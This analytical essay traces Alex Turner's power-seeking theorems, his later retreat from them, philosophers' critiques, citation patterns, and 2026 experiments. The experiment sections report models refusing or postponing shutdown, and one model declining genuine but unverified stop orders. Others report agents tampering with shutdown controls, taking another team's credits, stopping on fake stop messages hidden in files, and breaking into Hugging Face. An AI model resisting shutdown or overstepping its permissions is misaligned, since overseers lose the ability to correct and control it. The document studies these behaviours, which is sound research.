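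Turner had earlier described how poor exploration can break the symmetry. In his example, only two of a trillion possible actions lead to chocolate, and the rest lead to candy or a hug. An algorithm with limited training time will almost certainly never discover the chocolate, so the size of its reward makes no difference. He suggested measuring retargetability directly, by changing the reward function in simulated environments and checking whether the trained agents' behaviour also changes. That would be better evidence about trained systems than the reasoning about Montezuma's Revenge.

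### How much the sequel repaired

The general theorem no longer depends on optimal policies, so the repair succeeded in that respect. It also doesn't require agents to treat reward as their goal, but Turner and Tadepalli rely on a similar idea when they discuss real-world AI. They speculate that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. If so, they write, most settings of the reward function would produce agents that tend to seek power. They label this as speculation, but in the conclusion they state the prediction about advanced RL without that label.

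When Turner announced the sequel, he wrote that the 2021 paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal "super strongly", and that the sequel makes it "less hard". He explained that the sequel discusses utility functions and learned policies instead of optimal policies, and that he had edited it after recognizing the mistake. A change in the abstract fits this account. In the version in his thesis, Turner wrote only that real agents will not be "perfectly optimal", whereas the later abstract allows that trained agents may not be even approximately optimal.

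He also thought that the sequel, unlike the original, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes, and that it was the better paper for explaining power-seeking to machine learning researchers. But he hesitated to publicize it. He had come to believe that the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided, and whenever he imagined posting the paper, he felt that doing so would "just make it worse".

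In 2024 he included both papers among the counting arguments he considered irrelevant. This is harsher than the earlier verdict but compatible with it, because even when a training process is retargetable, the theorem only counts reward functions and doesn't predict which one designers will pick.

Turner suggested ways around the theorem when he first presented the idea. One is to know a lot about which objectives designers will specify. Another is to use a procedure biased towards harmless outcomes, and his example was imitation learning, which copies demonstrated behaviour. Developers first train language models to predict human-written text, which is a form of imitation. The theorem may therefore be less relevant to a chatbot with little RL training than to a system whose behaviour comes mostly from long RL training, although nobody has measured this.

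### Trained agents in new situations

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, both at DeepMind, start from the reward objection. They accept that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward. They assume instead that it learns some goal consistent with its behaviour in training, and ask what such goals would lead it to do in a situation it has never encountered.

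Krakovna and Kramar use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the "training-compatible goal set" as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. They assume that training picks one of these at random, with equal probability.

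Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on, and it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Permuting the rewards of the unfamiliar states doesn't change what was optimal in training, so every permuted version of a compatible goal is also compatible. If the agent can return to n of the states ahead often enough, each can be swapped with the shutdown state. The theorem about multiple swaps then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

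The result also depends on how Krakovna and Kramar count reward. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once but can collect another state's reward repeatedly. In the 2021 theorems, an agent in a terminal state receives that state's reward forever.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points in total from a shutdown worth 3 points, and 0.9 × 2 × 10 = 18 from staying forever at a dock worth 2 points per step. It then stays on under all six permutations instead of four. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If the remaining states could carry penalties, an agent might do better by shutting down.

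They list both conditions, a high discount factor and non-negative rewards, among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax. The other assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the new situation is cut off from everything seen in training.

This improves on the 2021 paper by allowing the learned goal to differ from the training reward. But it assumes the goal is chosen at random. Turner's objection to counting therefore applies again, because training didn't pick the addition network's function at random from those that fitted its examples. Krakovna and Kramar would need evidence that training is less selective about attitudes to shutdown than about arithmetic, which their proof doesn't provide.

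Krakovna later worked with other co-authors on *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), which examines when an agent that doesn't seek power in one setting will also not seek it in another. For developers who have already tested a particular system, this is more useful than knowing what share of possible goals would favour power, because they need to know how far they can trust that system in settings they haven't tested.

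### Reviews by philosophers

Outside reviewers have mostly asked whether the theorems support the further claim that AI will permanently take control from humanity. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raised five challenges to the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He revised two of these and added another argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Of the theorems by Turner and his co-authors, he examines only those from 2021 in detail, but he expects many of his points to apply to the extensions.

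Thorstad separates three claims that people often combine under the name "instrumental convergence". The first is that power would help an agent achieve many goals, the second is that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeed. The case for catastrophe requires the third claim, which is the strongest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

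Thorstad objects that the theorems support the wrong premise. They are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs agents that set out to disempower people. In his view, resistance to shutdown matters mainly as a reply to those who say we could simply switch such an agent off. His objection differs from Turner's because it would apply even if trained agents were perfectly optimal. A defender can reply that the 2021 paper explicitly doesn't claim to prove that agents will disempower people, and that an agent that resists correction is dangerous even if it doesn't want to rule anyone. But Thorstad is right that the paper offers only a conjecture to link avoiding shutdown with taking resources from others.

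Thorstad's 2026 argument about permuted values is much closer to Turner's later view. He argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not the ones it would have after a permutation. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

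In the 2024 paper, Thorstad made a related complaint, that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. He argued that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, while the theorems show at most that designers need to exercise some judgment. This agrees with Turner's objection that counting goals can't replace an account of training. A defender has to argue separately that designers will find it hard to instil the right goals, and can point to CoinRun as a small example of training that instilled the wrong one. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but he doesn't think existing examples come close to the degree of misalignment that the catastrophe argument requires.

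Another of Thorstad's challenges, which he calls the "wise fool" problem, is that the arguments treat AI systems as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple forms of RL that can't capture even human thinking. He adds that people may confuse the function a system is trained on with whatever it learns to optimize internally. That distinction is the main point of Turner's objection about reward. The sequel partly answers the "wise fool" problem because its theorem applies to any retargetable procedure, however sophisticated its reasoning. But it doesn't explain which goals such a system would learn.

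He also objects that the theorems leave out moral understanding and moral motivation. In the 2026 paper, he reports asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the machines in older thought experiments, and Turner made a similar point about robots and vases, but it is weak evidence about how an agent will behave during days of unsupervised work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's servers is wrong, so the attack, though nowhere near a takeover, is a reason not to rely on a model's answers to predict its behaviour.

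In his most technical challenge, Thorstad asks whether a simple fix would remove the threat. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. He suggests that the agent could count sheep there. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the 2021 theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. Defenders who accept this conclusion have a way to retire dangerous agents. They could reply that a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then they could no longer assume that the number of states predicts what the agent will do.

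Turner had conceded much of this in 2021, when he agreed with Daniel Filan that the Pac-Man result depends on which endings the modeller treats as different. A defender's best reply is probably to accept that only differences relevant to the agent's goals should count. Turner in effect proposed this when he suggested that the theorems might apply to a system's internal utility function, defined over its own concepts. This would answer the Dreamland objection, but researchers would have to find out what distinctions the system makes before they could apply a theorem. A defender could also object that an agent that heads for Dreamland under most reward functions would be of little use for any job.

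Thorstad draws on *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. As Thorstad reports it, Gallow finds that if we assume little about what artificial agents want, we can expect them to favour only a few things, such as keeping their options open, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow argues that these preferences needn't lead agents to disempower people, and that doing so could even close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. His results still give some support to a limited version of the thesis, because an agent that protects its options and its current goals would have some reason to resist being switched off or retrained.

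*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) more directly defends a limited version of the thesis that power is a convergent goal, using a formal notion of power close to the one in the 2021 paper. It concludes that the thesis has some truth but may not let us predict much about what future agents will do. This is close to Turner's complaint about forecasting, but it concerns the usefulness of the thesis itself, not just the use of optimal policies.

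The paper makes an exception for agents that could acquire absolute or near-absolute power, for which it considers the thesis more likely to be predictive. This may be because near-absolute power would help with almost any goal, so the details of the goal would matter less. A modest increase in power may not be worth the effort for a particular goal, as with the detour in the 2021 paper that adds an option the agent probably won't use. But an agent that objects to taking near-absolute power, as Thorstad objects to robbing banks, could still decline it. The paper also doesn't try to defend the whole argument from power-seeking to catastrophe.

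## Where the corrections were recorded and how often such corrections are noticed

Turner published most of his criticism of his own work on blogs, but academic readers are more likely to look for the papers in conference proceedings or on the preprint archive arXiv. Whether they learn of his doubts therefore depends a good deal on which copy they open.

### The papers

The NeurIPS page for the 2021 paper has no correction notice. In the abstract there, Turner and colleagues write of agents seeking power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them", while the arXiv abstract has "in pursuit of their objectives". The arXiv wording is a little safer because it doesn't imply that a trained agent takes on whatever objective its designers wrote down, but readers are unlikely to recognize it as a warning.

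Turner has said that he added disclaimers about reward to the paper, and that this made it "at least passable" in that respect. At least one disclaimer is in the arXiv text, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, reproduces it as a footnote in the introduction in its entry *Turner et al. formal results*. In the footnote, Turner and colleagues write that the paper assumes "reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals". They add that this is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and untrue in others, and they refer readers to an argument Turner made in 2022.

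The footnote is about a 2022 argument, so it can't have been in the arXiv version of December 2021 and must have first appeared in the next version, from January 2023. An older text of the paper is consistent with this, since none of its 38 references is from 2022.

The footnote is in the right place, because it qualifies the sentence that calls optimal policies a reasonable formalization of highly intelligent agents. The abstract has no equivalent. The footnote's wording is slightly off, because the proofs don't need the assumption. It is needed only to apply the results about optimal policies to trained ones. The 2023 revision also can't include Turner's criticism of counting arguments, since it came more than a year before his 2024 essay on them.

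The wiki entry shows how easily readers can miss such a warning. Its summary moves from optimal policies to "intelligent RL agents" with no mention of the change. The footnote is on the same page, but only in the stored copy of the paper below the summary. The entry rates the paper "good quality", but that rating is for arXiv as a whole, not for this paper. Six other wiki pages cite the paper, including one on the case for existential risk from AI.

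The sequel appeared at NeurIPS in late 2022, after Turner had changed his mind about reward, so Turner and Tadepalli could put nearly the same footnote in the published version. The other three main papers had appeared at their conferences before he changed his mind.

Turner's thesis dates from May 2022, two months before he listed the reward mistake on his website. In the chapter based on the sequel, he predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A careful reader could infer from that clause that the prediction covers only policies that optimize their training reward, but Turner doesn't warn there that this condition might often fail.

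The first AUP paper was last revised on arXiv in June 2020, two years before Turner called the method pointless for AGI alignment, so it can't include that verdict. The omission matters mainly to readers who hope to restrain a superhuman system with AUP, because they would have to find his retrospective separately.

### The posts

Turner warns readers much more strongly about his informal writing than about the formal paper. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he calls the post beautiful but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He expects it to harm readers' intuitions about alignment research unless they have already absorbed his argument about reward, and he tells anyone who will read only one of his alignment posts to read that argument instead. He refers readers to the sequel for a more realistic treatment. Four months earlier,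 he and his co-authors had noted in a footnote to the formal paper that its assumption about reward is sometimes untrue.

The difference matters because LessWrong readers have a fair chance of coming across Turner's criticisms anyway, while the DeepMind researchers whom Victoria Krakovna referred to the power-seeking paper would have received the formal version.

On his website, Turner has put a standard note above old posts from both lines of work. He writes there that the post treats reward functions as "specifying goals", which he calls "a misconception that can seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works".

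The note's wording is the same each time, so readers can't tell from it which parts of a post are affected. One of these posts announces the first AUP paper, which tested agents in five gridworlds. Most of those agents planned with a perfect model of their world, so the reward function did specify their goal. The note is a fair warning against assuming that a trained neural network would behave the same way, but it gives no reason to doubt the gridworld results.

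Turner put a different notice above his early list of criteria for impact measures. Among other things, he had wanted a measure that didn't depend on human values, worked in any computable environment and never made an agent harder to correct. He now writes, "I no longer endorse this way of grading impact measures", and refers readers to his later series *Reframing Impact*. This is more useful than the standard note in that readers learn what replaced the old material, but he doesn't say which criteria he thinks were wrong.

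Turner made his most specific correction to the power-seeking theorems in a post that also has the standard note. He had said on AXRP he hadn't studied what happens when a reward function gives points for a few features of the world instead of assigning a separate number to every state. In the post, he addresses this question and says it is unrealistic to assume that designers might specify any permutation of a reward function.

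Suppose an agent can go left and stay at the point (−1, −1), or go right and stay at (1, 1). Its reward per step is one weight times its first coordinate plus another weight times its second. With weights of −1 and −2, it earns 3 points per step on the left and −3 on the right, so it goes left. Swapping the weights doesn't change these rewards. If both weights are positive, it goes right in either order. The pairing argument behind the theorems fails here because no permutation of the weights turns a preference for left into a preference for right.

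Features can also strengthen the result. In another of Turner's examples, the agent can reach only a triangle if it goes left, but can reach either a circle or a star if it goes right. If its reward depends only on the shape it ends up on, at least two-thirds of the permutations favour going right. Turner could guarantee only half by counting individual states in the same environment.

He then applies this reasoning to training by imagining an agent that learns the strategy game StarCraft II and is rewarded according to the resources it holds at the end. If every resource has a negative weight in the reward, he expects the agent to learn to throw its resources away, after which losing would no longer affect its reward. If at least one weight is positive, he expects it to learn to gather that resource, which requires staying alive. He did not train any agents to test this, and he admits that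 people could have reached the same conclusion without the theory.

Anyone who wants to apply the theorems to a realistic reward function needs this post more than the standard note above it. The correction concerns the mathematics of permutations, so it would still be necessary even if trained agents did pursue reward. Designers can check whether it applies to their own reward function by asking whether somebody might plausibly write the permuted versions.

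Turner has also revised some of his revisions. When he announced the sequel, he praised the first power-seeking paper in a footnote for taking a more pessimistic tone about AGI. He later added a footnote to that footnote, saying that as of September 2024 he no longer felt so pessimistic about the technical side of alignment and attributed most of the remaining danger to misuse. The 2022 essay on reward that the warning notes refer to has a 2023 amendment limiting it to certain training algorithms. Citations of Turner's view of these results should therefore include a date.

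### What a retraction would involve

Turner wrote that he fantasized about retracting the 2021 paper, but he did not say he had asked anyone to retract it. On arXiv, authors can withdraw a paper by adding a new version marked as withdrawn, with a reason. Earlier versions remain available, so readers could still find the theorems after a withdrawal.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, advises editors to consider retraction when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, for example because of a major error or fabricated data. It recommends a correction when a small part of an otherwise reliable publication is misleading. A conference that applied this standard to the power-seeking paper would have good grounds to correct it but weak grounds to retract it, because Turner doesn't claim that any of the proofs fail.

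None of his four co-authors has publicly asked for a retraction. They might reasonably object to one, since it would suggest to most readers that the mathematics was wrong.

Adding one sentence to the arXiv abstract, saying that the theorems are about optimal policies and don't establish what training produces, would reach more readers than the footnote does, including people who never open the paper. Authors can revise an arXiv paper and its abstract at any time, and this paper has already been revised once to add a caveat. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings would stay as it was.

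### How often readers notice a retraction

Researchers have studied formal retractions much more than informal reassessments, and mainly in biomedicine. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, compared biomedical articles retracted between 1972 and 2006 with similar articles that were not. They found that retraction reduced an article's yearly citations by roughly two-thirds. The comparison matters because citations to most papers eventually fall anyway.

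Authors who cite a paper after its retraction rarely mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 7,813 retracted papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They collected 13,252 passages that cited these papers after retraction, and only 722 (5.4 percent) acknowledged it. They also found that retraction did not change how other authors wrote about the papers.

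An older study had a similar result. Budd, Sievert and Schultz (1998), in *Phenomena of Retraction*, found that 235 retracted articles had received 2,034 citations after their retraction notices. Of the 299 citations they read, only 19, or about 6 percent, mentioned the retraction.

Some of those authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, so the figures overstate how many ignored a notice they could have seen. Even so, a retraction notice is far easier to find than Turner's remarks, because the publisher issues it and databases such as PubMed mark the article as retracted. If only about one citation in eighteen acknowledges such a notice, the share that acknowledges a paragraph on an author's website is probably not much higher. The main reason to expect a higher share is that AI alignment is a small field where many researchers read the same forum.

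There is less reason to expect citations to fall after Turner's criticism of the power-seeking paper than after a retraction. Researchers avoid a retracted clinical trial because its data may be false and citing it could embarrass them. Someone who cites a correct theorem for what it proves doesn't run that risk, whatever the lead author now thinks of its importance. A fall in citations to the power-seeking paper after 2022 wouldn't by itself show that Turner's criticism was responsible, because the paper was also getting older and interest was moving from game-playing agents to language models.

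### When authors lose confidence

The closest comparison to Turner's statements is probably the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to say publicly that they no longer believed one of their own findings. Rohrer and colleagues (2021) received 13 statements and published the results in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. Researchers qualified if they had lost confidence in the main result of an empirical study because of a problem with its design or analysis, and if they accepted responsibility for the error.

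Rohrer and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey of researchers in several disciplines, and 44 percent of the 315 respondents said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Researchers with doubts may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower, but it would have to be far lower to match the small number of public statements. Rohrer and colleagues concluded that such doubts are common but rarely enter the public record. By that standard Turner is unusually open, though he recorded his doubts where many readers won't look.

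But his case would not have qualified for the project, because the power-seeking paper isn't an empirical study and he still believes its main results. This affects how much weight his change of mind should carry. A psychologist may know things about a study that readers can't find in the article, such as that the team tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. When that psychologist loses confidence, readers learn something new about the evidence.

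Readers can check Turner's objections without relying on his authority, because the theorems' conditions and the way policy-gradient algorithms use reward are both public. Richard Ngo raised much the same criticism while Turner was still defending the work. Readers can also disagree with Turner, as Krakovna did about the value of the power-seeking research.

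## How papers have cited the power-seeking theorems before and after

If Turner's doubts changed how other researchers use the power-seeking theorems, the way they cite the 2021 paper should have changed too. A citation is scoped if it states the theorems' conditions (optimal policies, an MDP, and a count over permuted reward functions), and unscoped if it omits them and uses the paper to support a claim about real AI systems. Other works extend or criticize the mathematics. Turner's earliest dated criticisms are from mid-2022, so citations from before July 2022 show how people used the paper before those criticisms.

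### Twelve citing works

Online searches turned up twelve works that cite the paper. The table sorts them by date and by use.

| Period | Scoped | Unscoped | Extension | Criticism | Use unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2022 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| July 2022 to 2024 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The sample shows only that the three works under "use unknown" cite the paper. Crawford reports in the essay *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* (2023) that two general arguments for taking AI risk seriously cite it, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2023). The third work, Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), lists the paper in its references.

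This sample is small and not random, so it can't give a rate for the whole literature. Searches for a well-known dispute probably find the paper's critics more easily than they find authors who mention it in passing, and Thorstad wrote three of the twelve works. The biggest problem is that there are hardly any "before" works to compare with. The earliest row contains Carlsmith's report and the first version of the sequel, which Turner co-wrote. Yearly citation totals, which the sample doesn't include, wouldn't fill this gap because they would show how often authors cite the paper, not what they claim when they do.

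### What the citations support

The most recent citation is also the clearest example of citing the theorems without stating their limits. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) write that "Prior theory suggests that agents may resist shutdown" and cite eight works, including both of Turner's theorem papers and Krakovna and Kramar's extension. The sentence isn't false, since it claims only that agents "may" resist, and Turner himself accepts that AI systems could seek power. But the agents in the study are language models, and the paper doesn't mention that the 2021 theorems apply to such agents only with a further premise about what training produces.

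The omission does little harm here, because the researchers test shutdown directly and none of their results depends on the theory. They probably left out the conditions for brevity, since one of them, Elliott Thornley, has written theoretical work on shutdown himself. But they could have limited the claim in one sentence, by writing that in MDPs with certain symmetries, optimal policies avoid shutdown under most permutations of the reward function, and that trained agents may or may not do the same.

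In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) claim more modestly that formal work on power-seeking gives "a theoretical basis" for treating whether AI systems behave this way as a well-defined question. They don't say that the theory predicts the answer. But the theorems support their study less than this claim implies, because POWER is defined for a known MDP and a known distribution of reward functions, and nobody can write down either for a language model working at a command line. The question is well-defined in their study because they specify in advance which actions count.

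The third unscoped citation is a footnote in a survey for philosophers. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explain why money and other resources would help an AI system with many goals, then refer readers to both theorem papers as "attempts to formally prove" that various behaviours are instrumentally convergent. The proofs are sound, and the doubt is about whether they apply to real systems, but the cautious word "attempts" could suggest that the proofs themselves may have failed.

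Only one citation in the sample, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), states any of the theorems' conditions. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach language to apes. It describes a concern that gaining power serves a model best whatever its objective, even if people lose out. The reason it gives is that power yields the highest "return averaged over all theoretically possible reward functions", evidently a reference to the 2021 paper.

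The citation gets the averaging right but omits optimal policies and MDPs, and the theorems don't show that people lose out. Its reasoning also moves from an average over reward functions to every single goal. A more powerful state does better on that average almost by definition, but this doesn't mean that gaining power is best for whatever objective a model has, as the detour in the 2021 paper illustrates. The citation is in the scoped column because it mentions the average, but a stricter reader could leave that column empty.

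The two extensions keep the 2021 definitions but change the assumptions. In the sequel, for example, a trained policy seeks power when its actions "navigate to states with high average optimal value". This is the 2021 definition applied to a policy that need not be optimal. Extensions of this kind have to state the original assumptions because their purpose is to relax them.

Crawford is the most dismissive of the critics. Writing for a general audience, he said the paper was apparently the main theoretical reference on power-seeking, but that it shows only that an agent heading towards a larger part of the state space is more likely to optimize a random reward function. He concluded that this "doesn't add much to our understanding" beyond the intuition that it's better to have options. His summary leaves out the symmetry conditions, without which a larger region needn't be better for most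 reward functions. But he saw that the result is about a range of reward functions, not any particular system.

Citing the theorems without their conditions matters more when more of an argument depends on them. According to Thorstad, Carlsmith's case for existential risk has six premises, and people defend two of them by appealing to instrumental convergence: that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. If an author used the theorems to establish either premise without stating their conditions, the omission would weaken the whole argument, unlike the omission in the introduction to *ShutdownMod*.

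A citation doesn't necessarily show what the citing author thinks of the theorems, either. Richard Ngo had told Turner that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, but the paper he wrote with Chan and Mindermann cites the 2021 result. An author may cite a paper because it is the standard reference, because it first formalized an idea, or because reviewers expect it.

### Who mentions Turner's change of mind

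Crawford comes closest. After asking on Twitter about the basis for expecting power-seeking, he wrote in July 2023 that the replies seemed to confirm his understanding of the paper, and that "even the author himself perhaps regrets the paper or the way it was presented". This was more than a year before Turner wrote about retraction, and Crawford used the possible regret to support a conclusion he had already reached.

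It is more surprising that Thorstad's 2026 paper on instrumental convergence cites only the two theorem papers and none of the essays or notes in which Turner reassessed them. Thorstad criticizes the 2021 theorems in detail, and his argument about permuted values is very close to Turner's later objection to counting. It would have helped his case to add that the theorems' lead author now agreed with much of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also cites both theorem papers but nothing that Turner wrote alone.

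Thorstad's 2026 paper cites informal sources, including a draft report on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, and one of his own blog posts. He probably left out Turner's statements because he hadn't come across them or didn't think they added anything to the argument. He also twice lists a 2020 chapter by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider on merging with AI among the follow-up theorems, evidently confusing the two Turners. Such mistakes are another reason not to read too much into citations in this literature.

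Turner's preference for the sequel over the 2021 paper hasn't obviously changed how people cite them either. Biyani and colleagues cite both papers side by side without distinguishing them, as do Bales and colleagues. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who study trained systems, appear to cite only the 2021 paper.

In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar accepted the substance of the objection by assuming that an agent may learn a goal other than its training reward. Turner's doubts may have influenced Krakovna, since the two had discussed the value of the power-seeking work the year before. But the CoinRun experiment gave her the same reason to make that assumption.

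### The AI Safety Info summary

The clearest sign that Turner's criticism affected how someone described the theorems is in a discussion among volunteers and readers. AI Safety Info is a website that answers common questions about AI risk. In August 2023, the LessWrong user markov announced sixteen new answers on the site, including a summary of the power-seeking theorems (markov, 2023, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*). Someone from the project said the site had about 20,000 unique visitors a month.

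The commenter CarolusRenniusVitellius, who had read two of the theorem papers a few months earlier, objected to the summary's definition of power. He thought the theorems defined power by the number of states an agent can reach. Jannes Elstner, who had written the summary, correctly replied that the definition uses average optimal value across reward functions.

But the commenter's better objection was that the theorems describe a collection of agents, each with a different reward function, and support few conclusions about any one of them. Designers don't pick from that collection at random. RLHF, for example, is meant to concentrate training on the reward functions people like.

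He gave the example of a game in which an agent can quit at any of a million steps but is rewarded for quitting at only one of them. There are a million such reward functions, and for all but one of them the optimal policy is to continue at the first step. Designers can still train an agent to quit at step 436 by choosing the function that rewards it. He also pointed out that adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases the number of possible states, but nobody would expect a trained agent to prefer the room with extra atoms for that reason. Thorstad later made a similar point with Dreamland.

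Elstner agreed that Turner's own theorems don't prove a particular agent will likely seek power. He thought Krakovna and Kramar's paper did better because it doesn't pick reward functions at random. The commenter accepted that this was a more reasonable model but noted that its result depends on having one shutdown state and many states an agent can return to. If a designer provided a thousand times as many ways to end the episode, the ratio behind the result would change accordingly.

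He mentioned Turner only in his last comment, where he referred to "the comments from Turntrout" and wrote that the argument fails as soon as training favours some reward functions over others for reasons unrelated to how many there are. He then offered to add "a concise caveat" to the document underlying the summary.

Turner's remarks reached someone who was about to edit a public explanation of the theorems, but they didn't start the dispute. The commenter had found the main problem by reading the papers, and he cited Turner for support once he and Elstner largely agreed.

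An October 2025 copy of *What are the power-seeking theorems?* includes the caveat that the theorems "do not prove our certain doom", apply only to RL agents and rely on many simplifying assumptions. This caveat may predate the discussion, so it isn't evidence that the commenter changed anything. It also isn't the caveat he had argued for. The copy doesn't mention how designers or training select a reward function, and it still says the theorems predict that power-seeking will become more probable as agents become more advanced. The remark about RL agents is wrong for the sequel, which also covers ways of choosing that involve no learning.

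### Experiments on shutdown and instrumental behaviour

In 2023, Crawford looked for empirical evidence of power-seeking and found little. Anthropic had asked language models multiple-choice questions about whether they wanted money, power or survival. Testers had found an early version of GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In an OpenAI game of hide-and-seek, agents had learned to lock away ramps and boxes that their opponents could use. Crawford concluded that power-seeking had neither a strong theoretical nor a strong empirical basis. By 2026, researchers could give language models real work and observe how they responded when told to stop.

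To test how models respond to shutdown messages, Biyani and colleagues took records of AI agents doing ordinary work, cut each one off at some point, and inserted a message telling the agent to stop. A model then responded as if the session were its own. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask to verify that the message carried the operator's cryptographic signature. Continuing the task also counted as failing to comply.

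The researchers took 50 sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding assistants. They tested seven models with six versions of the stop message at ten positions in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

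The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, they hid a fake shutdown message in files or query results that the model read during its task. The correct response was to ignore the message. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a fake message |
|---|---|---|---|
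| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance to shutdown in the middle column may be caution about who is giving the order. Fable 5 ignored nearly every fake message, but it also failed to comply with almost a quarter of the real ones when it couldn't verify them. When it could verify them, it complied every time. Gemini had the opposite problem, since text in a spreadsheet could stop it. The theorems don't model this difficulty, because an agent in an MDP always knows what state it is in.

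Caution doesn't explain all the failures. In SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of failures, or a little under 1 percent of all tests, came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been mistakes rather than defiance, since in 18.5 percent of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. In others, the model put the task first. Kimi, told that it had nearly used up its token budget and must terminate, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

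Putting the task first is the closest match to the classic argument that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. It accounted for 12 to 26 percent of failures, depending on the source of the session. The researchers used another model to label these reasons, and they warn that a stated reason may not be the real one.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues studied a wider range of behaviour, using seven office-like tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down, and it can either request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, a cloud service is about to run out of money, and the agent can either apply for more or take credits from another team without approval.

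Each task came in eight versions. The rules could forbid the shortcut, cover it vaguely or allow it. The agent could be told that it was being monitored or that the stakes were critical. In one version, the official procedure was blocked. A program checked the final state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on interpreting what the agent wrote. The researchers ran ten models three times on each version of every task, for a total of 1,680 runs.

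Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect comparable to that of blocking the official procedure. Blocking it raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were in a similar position.

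The agents broke the rules mainly when that was the only way to finish the task. This pattern is equally consistent with means-end reasoning and with a simple habit of persisting with tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their label describes the type of action, not its cause.

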